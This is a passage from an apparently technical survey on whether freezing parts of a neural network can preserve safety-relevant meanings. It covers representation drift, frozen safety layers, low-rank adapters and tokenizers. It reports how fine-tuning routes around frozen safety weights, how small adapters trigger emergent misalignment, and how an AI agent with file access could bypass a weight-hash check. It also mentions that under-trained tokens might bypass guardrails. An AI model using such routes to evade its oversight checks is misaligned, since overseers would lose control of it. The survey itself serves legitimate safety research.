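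Odd reasoning text would not show whether meanings have drifted. A model that drops articles or repeats words may still use the remaining words in their normal senses. A researcher could test for drift by giving the reasoning steps to an earlier copy of the model and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion. They could also replace a strange expression with its apparent plain equivalent and check whether the model's answer changes. Rewarding the model for readable steps would be a risky substitute for these tests, because the relay's language model made messages look like English without fully restoring their meaning.

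### The claim that networks converge

Other work suggests that networks have a common structure to return to. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that separately trained networks converge, an idea Lin and colleagues also discuss. Huh's team reports that as vision models and language models grow, the two kinds increasingly match in which items they represent as similar, and suggests that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The paper makes no safety proposal, but if its hypothesis is right, the structure of the world should limit how far a well-trained network's concepts can drift.

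One way to measure the agreement is to take each of n items, find its k nearest neighbours in both networks, and count how many neighbours the two lists share:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_f(i) ∩ N_g(i)| / k.

Here N_f(i) and N_g(i) are the neighbours of item i in networks f and g. The overlap is high if both networks place a picture or description of a cat near those of tigers and far from those of trucks, even though their internal numbers differ.

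Huh and colleagues also have an account of what the networks converge on. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) restates it, a world model arranges events so that multiplying the codes of two events a and b together (their dot product) gives their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

This is zero when a and b occur together as often as chance predicts, and log 4 when they occur together four times as often. Networks that learn these frequencies from pictures or text would then arrive at the same arrangement.

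Later work has weakened the claim but not refuted it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that better models are more alike only on the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers haven't agreed on what the representations converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that challenge implies that some of the apparent agreement may come from a growing number of chance correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that different networks share semantic structure, but argues that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events because such a distribution is not a representation.

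*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a more basic problem, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a unit responds to cats and also to foxes seen at dusk, it might represent cats and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "cat or fox at dusk". Measures of how representations vary together can't distinguish these two cases, just as the output of Armstrong's network was ambiguous when it was trained only on black cats and white dogs. The paper suggests studying how a system uses a representation in a task.

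Even strong convergence would give a static module limited protection. If training swaps z₁ and z₂ in the small network, all distances between pictures stay the same, so the overlap between the old and new versions is perfect, but a frozen h would now interpret the code incorrectly. A fixed interpretation module needs its input code to stay the same number by number, and the measure doesn't capture this. It would also miss a private vocabulary like the one in the relay if the networks kept their internal arrangement of concepts and changed only the names. Convergence and language drift can therefore both be real, and fine-tuning can also distort internal features.

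The evidence for convergence also mainly concerns things that networks can observe in more than one way. A photograph and a sentence can both represent a red mug, but it's hard to say what photograph would represent "dignity". The comparison between vision and language models therefore doesn't address Lin and colleagues' worry about social and moral words. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people. If brains share the common representation, the factors that bring models closer to it should also bring them closer to recordings of brain activity. This resembles the comparison that Lin and colleagues want, but an overall similarity score still wouldn't show whether a model and a person understand a particular moral word in the same way.

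### Measuring whether a meaning survives

In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) replace the question of whether a system has grounded symbols with an audit of several measurements, which can be applied to particular words. The audit could test whether holding part of a network fixed has worked, though they don't propose doing so. An auditor must first choose a context, a type of meaning, the disturbances that the system should withstand and the range of cases to sample.

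The measurement closest to drift is called preservation. For a single word s, it requires

d(M(s), I(s)) ≤ ε,

where M(s) is the meaning the system gives to the word in the chosen context, I(s) is the intended meaning, d is a distance between meanings and ε is the largest error the auditor will accept. For a robot in a kitchen, M("mug") might be the region of the camera image that it picks out, and d the extent to which that region fails to overlap with the real mug. For a language model, d might compare the model's code for "cat" with a reference based on people's judgments of similarity.

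Lu and colleagues' artificial game is a simple case because its dictionary gives the intended word for every property. If a right word counts as 0 and a wrong one as 1, a sender that gets 65 per cent of its words right has an average error of 0.35. Quigley and Maynard call a system a "drifter" when its basic meanings have become corrupted, so that errors spread into everything it builds from them, even if its rules for combining words are perfect.

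Social words are much harder to audit than physical ones. "Marriage" names a legal status, implies rights and duties, and carries expectations about conduct, so an auditor must first decide which of these to test. The auditor could then measure how much effort two speakers need to repair a misunderstanding, or ask people for ratings. Quigley and Maynard note that each choice assumes a theory of what makes social meanings similar, and that researchers have not agreed on one. Physical words can cause problems too, since what English speakers call a "river" may fall under several words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. The acceptable error also depends on the use, and is much smaller for a medical system than for a casual chatbot.

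The audit describes a system at one moment, and Quigley and Maynard leave changes over time to future work. They suggest treating the preservation error as a function of time, ε(τ). To test a static module, an auditor could measure ε(τ) for the same words and contexts before and after freezing. If both perception and interpretation are static, each word's error should stay constant for the same complete input, including any error present at freezing. A shift within a conversation, like the one Lampinen and colleagues observed, would appear as different errors in different contexts.

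A constant curve doesn't guarantee that the system acts on the preserved meaning. For this, Quigley and Maynard have another measurement, the average causal effect of an internal mechanism m:

ACE(m) = E[P(success | m on) − P(success | m off)].

An auditor switches the mechanism off and measures how much less often the system succeeds at the task. This is hard to do in a large network, where it's often unclear which parameters make up a mechanism. A static module with a definite boundary would be easier to switch off. If the task is to follow a rule about harm, and the system follows it almost as often without the module, the trainable part is making its decisions some other way, even if the module has preserved its concept of harm.

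## How a module is fixed and what that guarantees

There are four main ways to fix part of a network, and they differ most in who can undo them. The simplest is to leave the module's weights out of training. The optimizer, the program that carries out gradient descent, updates only the weights on a list, so any weight left off keeps its value. Whoever runs the training can put the weights back with a line of code, and if a company publishes the model's weights, so can anyone who downloads them. However, some networks contain normalisation layers that keep running averages of the data passing through them, and in common software these averages still change during training even when the layer's weights are off the list. The module then computes something slightly different, although its weights haven't changed.

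A second method is to block the error signal. In the small network, the signal reaches g by passing back through h:

∂L/∂θ_g = ∂L/∂y · ∂h/∂z · ∂g/∂θ_g.

An engineer can make the software treat this product as zero at z, so that errors in y no longer change g. The people who control the training code can remove this block as easily as they can edit the list. The weights of g may still change if a different error signal reaches them by another route, or if the optimizer applies weight decay, which routinely shrinks weights without needing an error signal.

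Leaving h off the list freezes it, but training can still shape a trainable g around it if the signal passes through h. The factor ∂h/∂z then pushes g towards codes that change h's output in whatever direction lowers the error. A block between g and h removes this pressure, though a system that learns from rewards by trial and error could still arrive at the same codes.

Operators can also check that a module hasn't changed instead of trusting the training code. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. An operator can record the fingerprint of the weights at time T and refuse to start the system unless the current weights produce the same one. This detects changes but doesn't prevent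 them, and anyone who can replace the stored fingerprint or the checking program can bypass the check, including an AI agent with permission to edit those files.

### A fixed circuit

Building the function into hardware puts it beyond the reach of the training program. Sudhakar (2026), in *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems*, proposes this explicitly as a safety measure, for cheap devices that see through a camera and act on the physical world. The design has not reached the prototype stage. It starts with several small neural classifiers, each of which answers one question about the image, such as what kind of object it shows. Each classifier sends the number of its most probable class to the "amygdala circuit", a lookup table on a chip:

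action = f(π(c₁, …, c_N)).

Here c₁ to c_N are the class numbers, π is a fixed order of priority among the classifiers, and f picks one action from a set O. The designer fills in the table for the combinations that matter. Every other combination leads to a safe default, such as doing nothing or calling a person.

The chip's output pins connect directly to the circuits that drive the motors or valves, and nothing else can send commands to those circuits. Sudhakar concludes that the action always belongs to O, whatever goes wrong in the classifiers, as long as the chip, the data connection and the drive circuits work correctly. On a factory line, O might contain four actions: pass the part, reject it, call a person, and halt the line. The device could then take no other action. But if a classifier mistakes a cracked part for a sound one, the device will pass it even when the hardware works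 correctly. Sudhakar acknowledges this and treats accurate perception as a separate problem.

The design deliberately leaves perception trainable, so a manufacturer can add abilities by retraining one classifier without changing the circuit. Sudhakar would require safety-critical devices to be recertified after such an update. This is sensible because the table receives only class numbers. If a retrained classifier lists its classes in a new order, class 7 may now be a different object, and the old table entry will trigger an action that the designer chose for the original object.

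The table sits on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can configure after manufacture, so anyone who can load a new configuration can rewrite the table. Sudhakar's assumptions cover faults in the chip but not this possibility. Changing a function etched permanently into a chip at the factory would require a new chip. In either case, whoever chooses the table's contents has great power over the device, and Sudhakar leaves open who should hold them to account.

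### Same numbers, same function, same meaning

Calling a module fixed can mean that its numbers, its function, or the meaning of its output for the whole system stays the same. A hash can check whether the numbers have changed. The function stays the same if the module gives the same output for every complete input. The meaning stays the same if the output still represents the same thing in the world and still affects the system's behavior in the same way.

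Keeping a module's numbers constant usually keeps its function constant, but not always, as the running averages show. The function can also stay the same when the numbers change. After the matching swaps in the small network, every answer is the same, but a hash of the weights no longer matches. Engineers can catch most of these mismatches by including the running averages and the program code in the hash and by replaying stored test inputs. However, they cannot establish what the function means by inspecting the module alone.

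Suppose a driverless car has a trainable perception module (the encoder) and a very simple, frozen interpretation module (the reader) that detects people. The reader has weights w = (1, 0). It computes the score w · z for each code z from the encoder and fires if the score is above 0.5. At time T, the encoder gives a person the code (1, 0) and a shop-window dummy the code (0.34, −0.94). Further training then rotates every code by 70 degrees.

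| What the camera sees | Code at time T | Score | Code after rotation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (0.34, 0.94) | 0.34 |
| Dummy | (0.34, −0.94) | 0.34 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

The reader now misses the person and fires for the dummy. Its weights are still (1, 0), a hash of them still matches, and it still gives the same score to any given code, but its output no longer means "person". Any rotation of more than 60 degrees would have made it miss the person, since cos 60° = 0.5.

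The car's overall performance may be unchanged, because a trainable planner that receives the same codes can change its weights from (1, 0) to (0.34, 0.94) and recognise people as well as before. If training measures only how well the planner drives, the results will not show that the safety reader has stopped working.

Now freeze the encoder at time T and let the reader train instead. The person keeps the code (1, 0) and the dummy keeps (0.34, −0.94). If training turns the reader's weights from (1, 0) to (0.34, −0.94), the person scores 0.34 and the dummy scores 1, exactly as in the table. For any rotation R and its reverse Rᵀ,

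w · (Rz) = (Rᵀw) · z,

so turning all the codes one way has the same effect as turning the reader the other way. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which of the two has moved.

Freezing both parts keeps the score for each image constant, but the planner could still learn to ignore the reader, in which case a detection would no longer make the car brake.

Training doesn't always rotate a representation in this way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers took an "honesty vector", a direction in the activations associated with honest answers, from the original model. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its honesty score from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering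 the fine-tuned model's activations with the old vector raised the honesty score to 74.6 or 79.4 per cent, depending on the steering method, and roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction.

A reader frozen on that direction might well have kept working. But the test covers only one direction and one kind of fine-tuning, which did not reward the model for moving away from a fixed reader. Steering also shows only that the old direction still affects behaviour, not that every honest answer is still encoded the same way.

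### How much frozen weights leave open

Engineers routinely freeze most of a network in order to change its behaviour cheaply. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a popular method for this, low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains small additions called adapters. If θ₀ is a frozen matrix of weights and x its input, the layer computes

y = θ₀x + UVx,

where V reduces x to r numbers and U turns these back into a full-sized output. The number r is the rank of the adapter. Training starts with U at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. With r = 1, V reduces the whole input to a single number, and U adds that much of one direction to the output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers beside almost 17 million frozen ones. *LoRA* reports results as good as or better than full fine-tuning on several language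 models, with up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights in the case of GPT-3.

In the driverless car, four trainable numbers would be enough to make the reader miss the person. Suppose the frozen encoder's last layer passes z on unchanged, and give that layer an adapter with V = (1, 0) and U = (−0.66, 0.94). The person's code becomes

(1, 0) + 1 × (−0.66, 0.94) = (0.34, 0.94),

which scores 0.34. The encoder and the reader both have all their original weights, and the car still doesn't detect the person.

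As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, engineers can merge a trained adapter into the model by computing θ = θ₀ + UV, so that it adds no running time. The finished model then no longer contains the weights that were frozen during training. A hash of the model would reveal this change. But if the engineers kept the adapter in a separate file, a hash of the original weights would still match even though the adapter had changed the model's behavior.

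Frozen weights can even be used on a completely different kind of input from the one they were trained on. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues took GPT-2, a language model trained on English text, and froze its attention and feedforward layers, which do nearly all of its computing. They trained only the input and output layers, the codes for each item's position and some scaling factors. On a task with small photographs, the trained parts made up about 0.086 per cent of the weights.

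The mostly frozen model classified 98.0 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.1 per cent for a transformer fully trained on the task. On the photographs, a larger frozen model reached 72.1 per cent, compared with 70.3 per cent for a fully trained one. It also did slightly better at sorting proteins into structural families, with 12.7 per cent against 9 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the frozen models, because large transformers are hard to train from scratch on such small datasets, and some of the fully trained ones had only three layers.

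When Lu and colleagues filled the frozen layers with random numbers instead, the digit score fell only to 91.7 per cent, about what a simple classifier achieves on the raw pixels, and the score on one logic task remained perfect. The frozen layers seem to supply general ways of combining information, and language training makes these better. The layers at either end determine what the information is about. The same frozen layers can process a sentence or a chain of amino acids, so keeping them constant does little to fix what their activations represent. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a static core keeps a system's concepts fixed, although the experiment was not about safety.

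Later work has reduced the trainable part much further. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, added rank-1 adapters to every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. The adapters contained less than 0.03 per cent as many weights as the model. Training them on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning raised the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 23 to 50 per cent, while full fine-tuning raised it to 60. Across three tests, the adapters achieved 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

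Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got a smaller Qwen2.5 model to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. So small a change was enough only with reinforcement learning, and training on example answers needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same result. Thirteen numbers can't hold much knowledge of mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the frozen weights, and training brought it out.

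### Small changes with broad effects

A small adapter can bring out harmful behavior in a frozen model. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly across many unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusals, in which the model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests. It cites 2025 experiments by Turner, Soligo and their colleagues in which the effect appeared even when the only trainable part was a single rank-1 adapter.

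In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured how the effect depends on adapter rank. They trained the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on programming requests paired with answers that contained unannounced security flaws. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, and another model judged the answers. With rank-1 adapters, 10.4 per cent of the answers were coherent and misaligned. The figure fell to 7.4 per cent at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. It was about 0.3 per cent when they trained all the weights on the same data.

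The method with the least trainable capacity therefore changed the model most broadly. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so it amplifies a direction that already exists in the frozen model, a sort of misaligned character who would write such code but also gives bad answers about everything else. Full training, they think, has room for a separate solution. In support, they found that low-rank training moved the model's activations towards this direction, while full training moved them away.

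The pattern is far from universal. Versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion weights gave at most about 2 per cent misaligned answers at every rank. When the training data was openly harmful medical advice, full training of the 32-billion-weight version produced about 22 per cent misaligned answers, so a large trainable part does not prevent misalignment either. All the models belong to one family, and some of the results come from a single training run.

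The same openness can improve a model. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter was enough to make a 14-billion-weight reasoning model safer while preserving its reasoning. A frozen model is evidently capable of a wide range of behaviour, and training relatively few added weights can make it much safer or much less safe.

### Frozen safety weights and frozen safety layers

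These experiments froze most of a model for convenience. A more direct test of the safety idea is to find and freeze the weights responsible for safe behaviour. Two teams tried this and got opposite results.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied Llama-2-chat, a language model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusals and to general ability. Less than 3 per cent of the weights seemed to matter for refusals but not for much else. Removing them made the model comply with most harmful requests while its general ability fell only moderately, so the method had found weights on which safety depended.

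However, freezing them gave only limited protection. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on harmless examples, which is known to weaken refusals by accident, and froze up to 67 per cent of all weights, starting with those most important for safety. They then tested the model on 100 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on ten examples, freezing cut the share of requests it failed to refuse from 53 to 23 per cent. After 100 examples, the share was 94 per cent without freezing and 89 per cent with it. They suggest that training builds new pathways that bypass the frozen safety mechanism.

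Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, froze whole layers instead. To choose which layers, they gave a model pairs of questions and compared the vectors at the last position of the text in each layer. In the early layers, the vectors for a harmful and a harmless question differed no more than those for two harmless questions. In the middle layers, they differed clearly more. Versions of the models from before safety training did not show this difference, which suggests that safety training created it. Li and colleagues narrowed the range by strengthening or weakening groups of layers and counting how often the model wrongly refused harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In Llama-2, the "safety layers" ran from layer 6 to layer 14.

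They fine-tuned four models on harmless conversations and measured the share of 520 harmful questions that each model answered. They also repeated the approach of Wei and colleagues, freezing the same proportion of scattered weights.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Scattered weights frozen | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion weights) | 5.8% | 44.4% | 43.7% | 9.6% |
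| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 3.3% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 7.1% |

Freezing the layers prevented most of the damage, while freezing scattered weights prevented almost none. Freezing contiguous layers elsewhere in the model didn't work either, so location also mattered. Performance on the fine-tuning task and a general knowledge test hardly changed.

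Li and colleagues think that the scattered weights may have more to do with understanding language than with safety. The difference between constant numbers and a constant function suggests a second reason. A unit in a layer adds up many inputs, and if some of its weights are frozen and others aren't, it computes

yᵢ = Σ_frozen wᵢⱼxⱼ + Σ_trainable wᵢⱼxⱼ.

The weights in the first sum stay fixed, but training can change the second sum until it cancels the first. Freezing scattered weights therefore doesn't preserve any part of the network's function. Freezing a block of complete layers does preserve the block's function, so it will still separate harmful questions from harmless ones as long as the codes it receives from earlier layers stay roughly the same. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but it fits the very different results the two methods gave on the same models and data.

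The percentages in the two papers are not comparable. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2 failed to refuse 94 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, while in Li and colleagues' experiment the same model failed to refuse only 10.6 per cent after fine-tuning on thousands of harmless conversations. Li and colleagues' training must have put much less pressure on the model's refusals, and their safety layers might have held up less well under Wei and colleagues' training.

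The protection weakened when Li and colleagues added harmful examples to the fine-tuning data. With 50 harmful examples among 1,000 normal ones, Llama-2 answered 26.0 per cent of the harmful questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.9 per cent with frozen safety layers. With 200 harmful examples, the figures were 93.5 and 68.3 per cent. The safety layers computed the same function in both cases, so the layers before or after them must have changed. Either the earlier layers sent them different codes, like the rotating encoder, or the later layers responded differently to their output, like the planner that ignores the reader. The results don't show which.

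Other work suggests that models may have no separate safety part to freeze. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared the weights of five Llama and Qwen models before and after safety training and extracted the main directions of change. If these directions affected only safety, blocking later training from moving the weights along them should have protected the models with little loss of other abilities. The team fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the change that lay along these directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in mathematics. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced harmfulness at about the same rate but hurt mathematics more.

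Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because a block of layers is a stage in the computation and can contain safety along with many other things. A designer who fixes such a block therefore also fixes whatever else is in it. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) likewise states that freezing safety weights is effective at keeping a model's original safety but limits how well the model can adapt.

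### Fixing the whole path or limiting what surrounds it

A supporter of static modules could reply that all these experiments fixed too little. In the car, the reader failed because a trainable encoder stood in front of it, or because a trainable planner came after it. A designer could instead give the reader its own static encoder, connect that encoder directly to the camera, and let the reader control the brakes through a switch that no planner can bypass:

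action = p(x) if h(g(x)) ≤ 0.5, and brake otherwise.

Here g, h and the switch are static. The planner p can have a separate encoder and learn freely, because nothing it learns affects the score. The person is still encoded as (1, 0) and scored 1, so the car brakes. For a given camera image, this arrangement preserves the module's meaning as well as its numbers and function. Sudhakar's circuit covers the second half of this path, from the class numbers to the action, and fixing the classifiers too would complete it.

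The guarantee covers only what the camera shows, and the planner still influences which images the static path receives because it controls where the car goes. Many rules also concern the results of an action rather than the present scene. To judge whether a plan would harm someone, a static module has to receive the plan. The planner produces that plan in a code it can change, which is the same problem as the rotating encoder. A full static path is therefore much easier to build for "stop if there is a person in front of the car" than for "do not harm people".

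The other reply is to keep the surroundings trainable but limit what they can do. Counting trainable weights is a poor way to set this limit. The 26 bytes (208 bits) trained by Morris and colleagues can encode at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model. That limits how many behaviours training can choose from, but not how much any of them can differ from the original. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, the smallest adapter did the most widespread damage. A small trainable part is easier to examine, though. Each of Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapters produces one number at each point in a text, so 448 numbers summarise everything the adapters are doing there. Many of them respond to recognisable things such as mathematical symbols.

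Limiting how far the trainable part can move a code gives a firmer guarantee. If training changes a code from z to z′, the reader's score can change by no more than

|w · z′ − w · z| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖z′ − z‖,

where the double bars stand for length. The car's reader has a w of length 1, so a person who scores 1 stays above the threshold as long as the code moves by less than 0.5. The 70-degree rotation moved it by about 1.15. A designer could build in a static cap that shortens any larger shift, and the reader would then detect that person whatever the adapter learned. But a person in fog who originally scored 0.55 has a margin of only 0.05. In a deep network, later layers can also enlarge a small shift, so the cap has to apply to the code that the reader actually receives.

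Designers might instead forbid movement in particular directions, but a constraint that reduces misalignment with one kind of training data can increase it with another. Drake and Eberstadt got less emergent misalignment when they trained a model on the insecure code but kept the changes at right angles to the direction of the misaligned character. When they steered the model away from the same direction during training on the harmful medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. This happened in all three training runs, while steering along random directions caused no increase. Drake and Eberstadt think that the direction was a dispensable shortcut for learning insecure code, but only one part of a more spread-out solution for learning harmful advice.

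## Fixing perception with frozen encoders and tokenizers

Nearly every language model already has a static perception module, its tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number before the text reaches the network. Developers build the tokenizer first, train the network on its output and leave the tokenizer unchanged. All leading language models still worked this way at the end of 2025, according to *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Developers have often frozen image encoders too, for efficiency or accuracy. None of the works discussed below proposes freezing as a safety measure, but they show what a fixed perception module preserves in practice and what its drawbacks are.

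### One word through a tokenizer

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Suppose the sample contains "harm" six times, "arm" three times and "are" twice. The pair "a" and "r" occurs 11 times, "r" and "m" nine times, and "h" and "a" six times, so the first merge creates "ar". Next, "ar" comes before "m" nine times, so the second merge creates "arm". Then "h" comes before "arm" six times, so the third creates "harm". If the developer stops there and numbers the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, the three new tokens are numbered 27, 28 and 29.

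To process new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

| Text | Tokens | Numbers the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| harm | harm | 29 |
| charm | c, harm | 3, 29 |
| hamr | h, a, m, r | 8, 1, 13, 18 |
| har | h, ar | 8, 27 |

The list of merges is static in the strict sense, because the same complete text gives the same numbers whatever the network learns. The network then looks up a trainable vector for each number. The tokenizer therefore fixes the units the network works with, but training can still change what they stand for, just as it could change the components that read the output of the car's frozen encoder.

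### What a fixed vocabulary costs

If "harm" is represented by the number 29, a network can't tell from that number that the word has four letters or ends in m. It has to learn this from other evidence, such as texts that spell the word out. Minixhofer and colleagues note that language models learn some spelling this way but still do poorly on tasks that depend on it. Typos cause trouble for a similar reason. A person reads "hamr" as a slip for "harm", but the two have no number in common.

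The last row of the table shows another problem. The tokenizer turned the complete word into 29 wherever it occurred in the training text, so the network was never trained on 8 and 27 followed by 13, the number for m. If a user's prompt breaks off after "har", the model will give m a very low probability, although any reader would expect it. Minixhofer and colleagues call this effect tokenization bias and list it among the drawbacks of tokenizers.

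A vocabulary can also contain tokens that rarely appear in the network's training text. Merging keeps its intermediate tokens, so "ar" remains in the toy vocabulary even though "arm" and "harm" have replaced it in most of its uses. If the training text contains no words like "are", the vector for 27 picks up no information from training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched a wide range of models for such under-trained tokens. In many models, the input vector of a token that never occurs gets no error signal, and weight decay can only shrink it, so an unusually short vector suggests an under-trained token. They then gave each model repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next, and counted the suspected tokens whose probability stayed below 1 per cent. These typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

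Some of the worst cases arose when developers reused a tokenizer. GPT-J, an open model, reused GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and the tokenizer suited it less well. Land and Bartolo tested 999 candidate tokens in each model and confirmed that 67 were under-trained in the largest GPT-2 they tested and 200 in GPT-J. One of the 200 was "SolidGoldMagikarp", an internet username, which was not among the tokens confirmed in GPT-2. Under-trained tokens can produce garbled output, and Land and Bartolo warn that attackers might use them to bypass a model's guardrails.

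However, a fixed vocabulary made this search possible, because its entries are numbered and a researcher can check them all. For OLMo, an open model with published training data, Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens and found 191 that failed. Their shortlist of 993 suspect tokens had already included 175 of these.

### Models that segment text for themselves

Computers store text as bytes, which have 256 possible values, and an English letter takes up one byte. A network that reads bytes directly needs no vocabulary, but its input is about four times as long. Several recent designs therefore group the bytes inside the model. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, used a small separate language model to estimate how uncertain each next byte is,

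H(xᵢ) = −Σ p(v | earlier bytes) log p(v | earlier bytes),

where the sum runs over all possible bytes v. A new group, or patch, starts wherever H exceeds a threshold. In the name "George R.R. Martin", the uncertainty is high at G and at the following e, then stays low to the end. G therefore forms a patch of its own and the rest of the name forms another. A small encoder summarises each patch for a large network, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes.

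Pagnoni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight version with the same computing budget as a model that used Llama 3's tokenizer. Their model averaged 61.1 per cent on seven standard tasks, and the tokenized model averaged 60.0. The two differed much more on noisy text and on CUTE, a set of exercises in handling letters and words. The comparison also included Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16 times as much text.

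| Test (per cent correct) | Llama 3 tokenizer | Llama 3.1 | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning, clean text | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| The same with noisy text | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| CUTE, all exercises | 27.5 | 20.0 | 54.1 |
| Joining spelled-out letters into a word | 30.1 | 3.6 | 99.9 |
| Deleting a word from a sentence | 75.5 | 84.5 | 56.1 |

Training on more text compensated for the tokenizer's disadvantage on noisy input but not on spelling. The byte model was worse at deleting whole words, so reading letters directly doesn't help on every task.

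A newer comparison suggests that tokenized models need not do this badly. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of byte and tokenized models with 200 million to 3 billion weights. On CUTE, the byte models scored over 99 per cent at every size, while the tokenized ones rose from 70 to 81 per cent as they got larger. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison with the table. They also found that byte models predicted text better than tokenized models with the same number of weights. When both were trained with the same amount of computing, the tokenized models did better, so a fixed tokenizer still saves a good deal of computing.

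The Byte Latent Transformer uses a small, separately trained uncertainty model to set patch boundaries before the main model learns from the patches. In effect, this replaces a static list of tokens with a static network. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts it among the methods that rely on heuristics.

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, made the segmentation itself trainable. Their model, H-Net, computes a boundary score at every byte t,

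p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1})),

where q_t and k_{t−1} are vectors that trainable weights produce from the model's codes for the current byte and the one before. If the vectors point the same way, the score is 0. If they are at right angles, it is ½, which is enough to start a new chunk, and if they point in opposite directions it is 1. The boundaries can therefore move whenever training changes those weights or codes. An extra term in the training error keeps the chunks near a chosen average length, because the model might otherwise leave every byte separate or merge so many that it loses important detail.

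The version of H-Net with two levels of chunks averaged 58.2 per cent on seven tasks, compared with 55.5 per cent for a tokenized model of 1.3 billion weights with matched computing and data. On a reasoning test with deliberately damaged text, H-Net scored 40.9 per cent and the tokenized model 32.3, although H-Net had no training on damaged text. H-Net also had a large advantage in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, scoring 66.3 per cent on a test of pronoun references, compared with 59.9 for the tokenized model.

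Both teams also report their results in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in which lower is better. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, warn that this measure isn't neutral between tokenizers, since

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token.

An untrained model that gives every token the same probability needs log₂V bits per token, where V is the vocabulary size. For a byte model, that is 8 bits per byte. For a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens that average four bytes each, it is about 14.6 / 4 = 3.6 bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined one network trained with 85 different tokenizers. Its bits per byte correlated only weakly with its scores on four tests, with coefficients between −0.30 and +0.02. H-Net's improvement from 0.730 to 0.715 bits per byte is therefore weak evidence by itself, and its task scores are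 stronger evidence.

A developer can also replace a tokenizer after a model has been trained. Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3, a finished 7-billion-weight model with an ordinary tokenizer, into a byte model called Bolmo, using less than 1 per cent of a typical pretraining budget. Bolmo kept the large network at the centre of Olmo 3. It came close to the original's general performance and did much better on tests about the letters in words. A developer can therefore replace a static perception module without starting again, if the new module learns to supply codes that the old network can use.

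### What becomes harder to inspect

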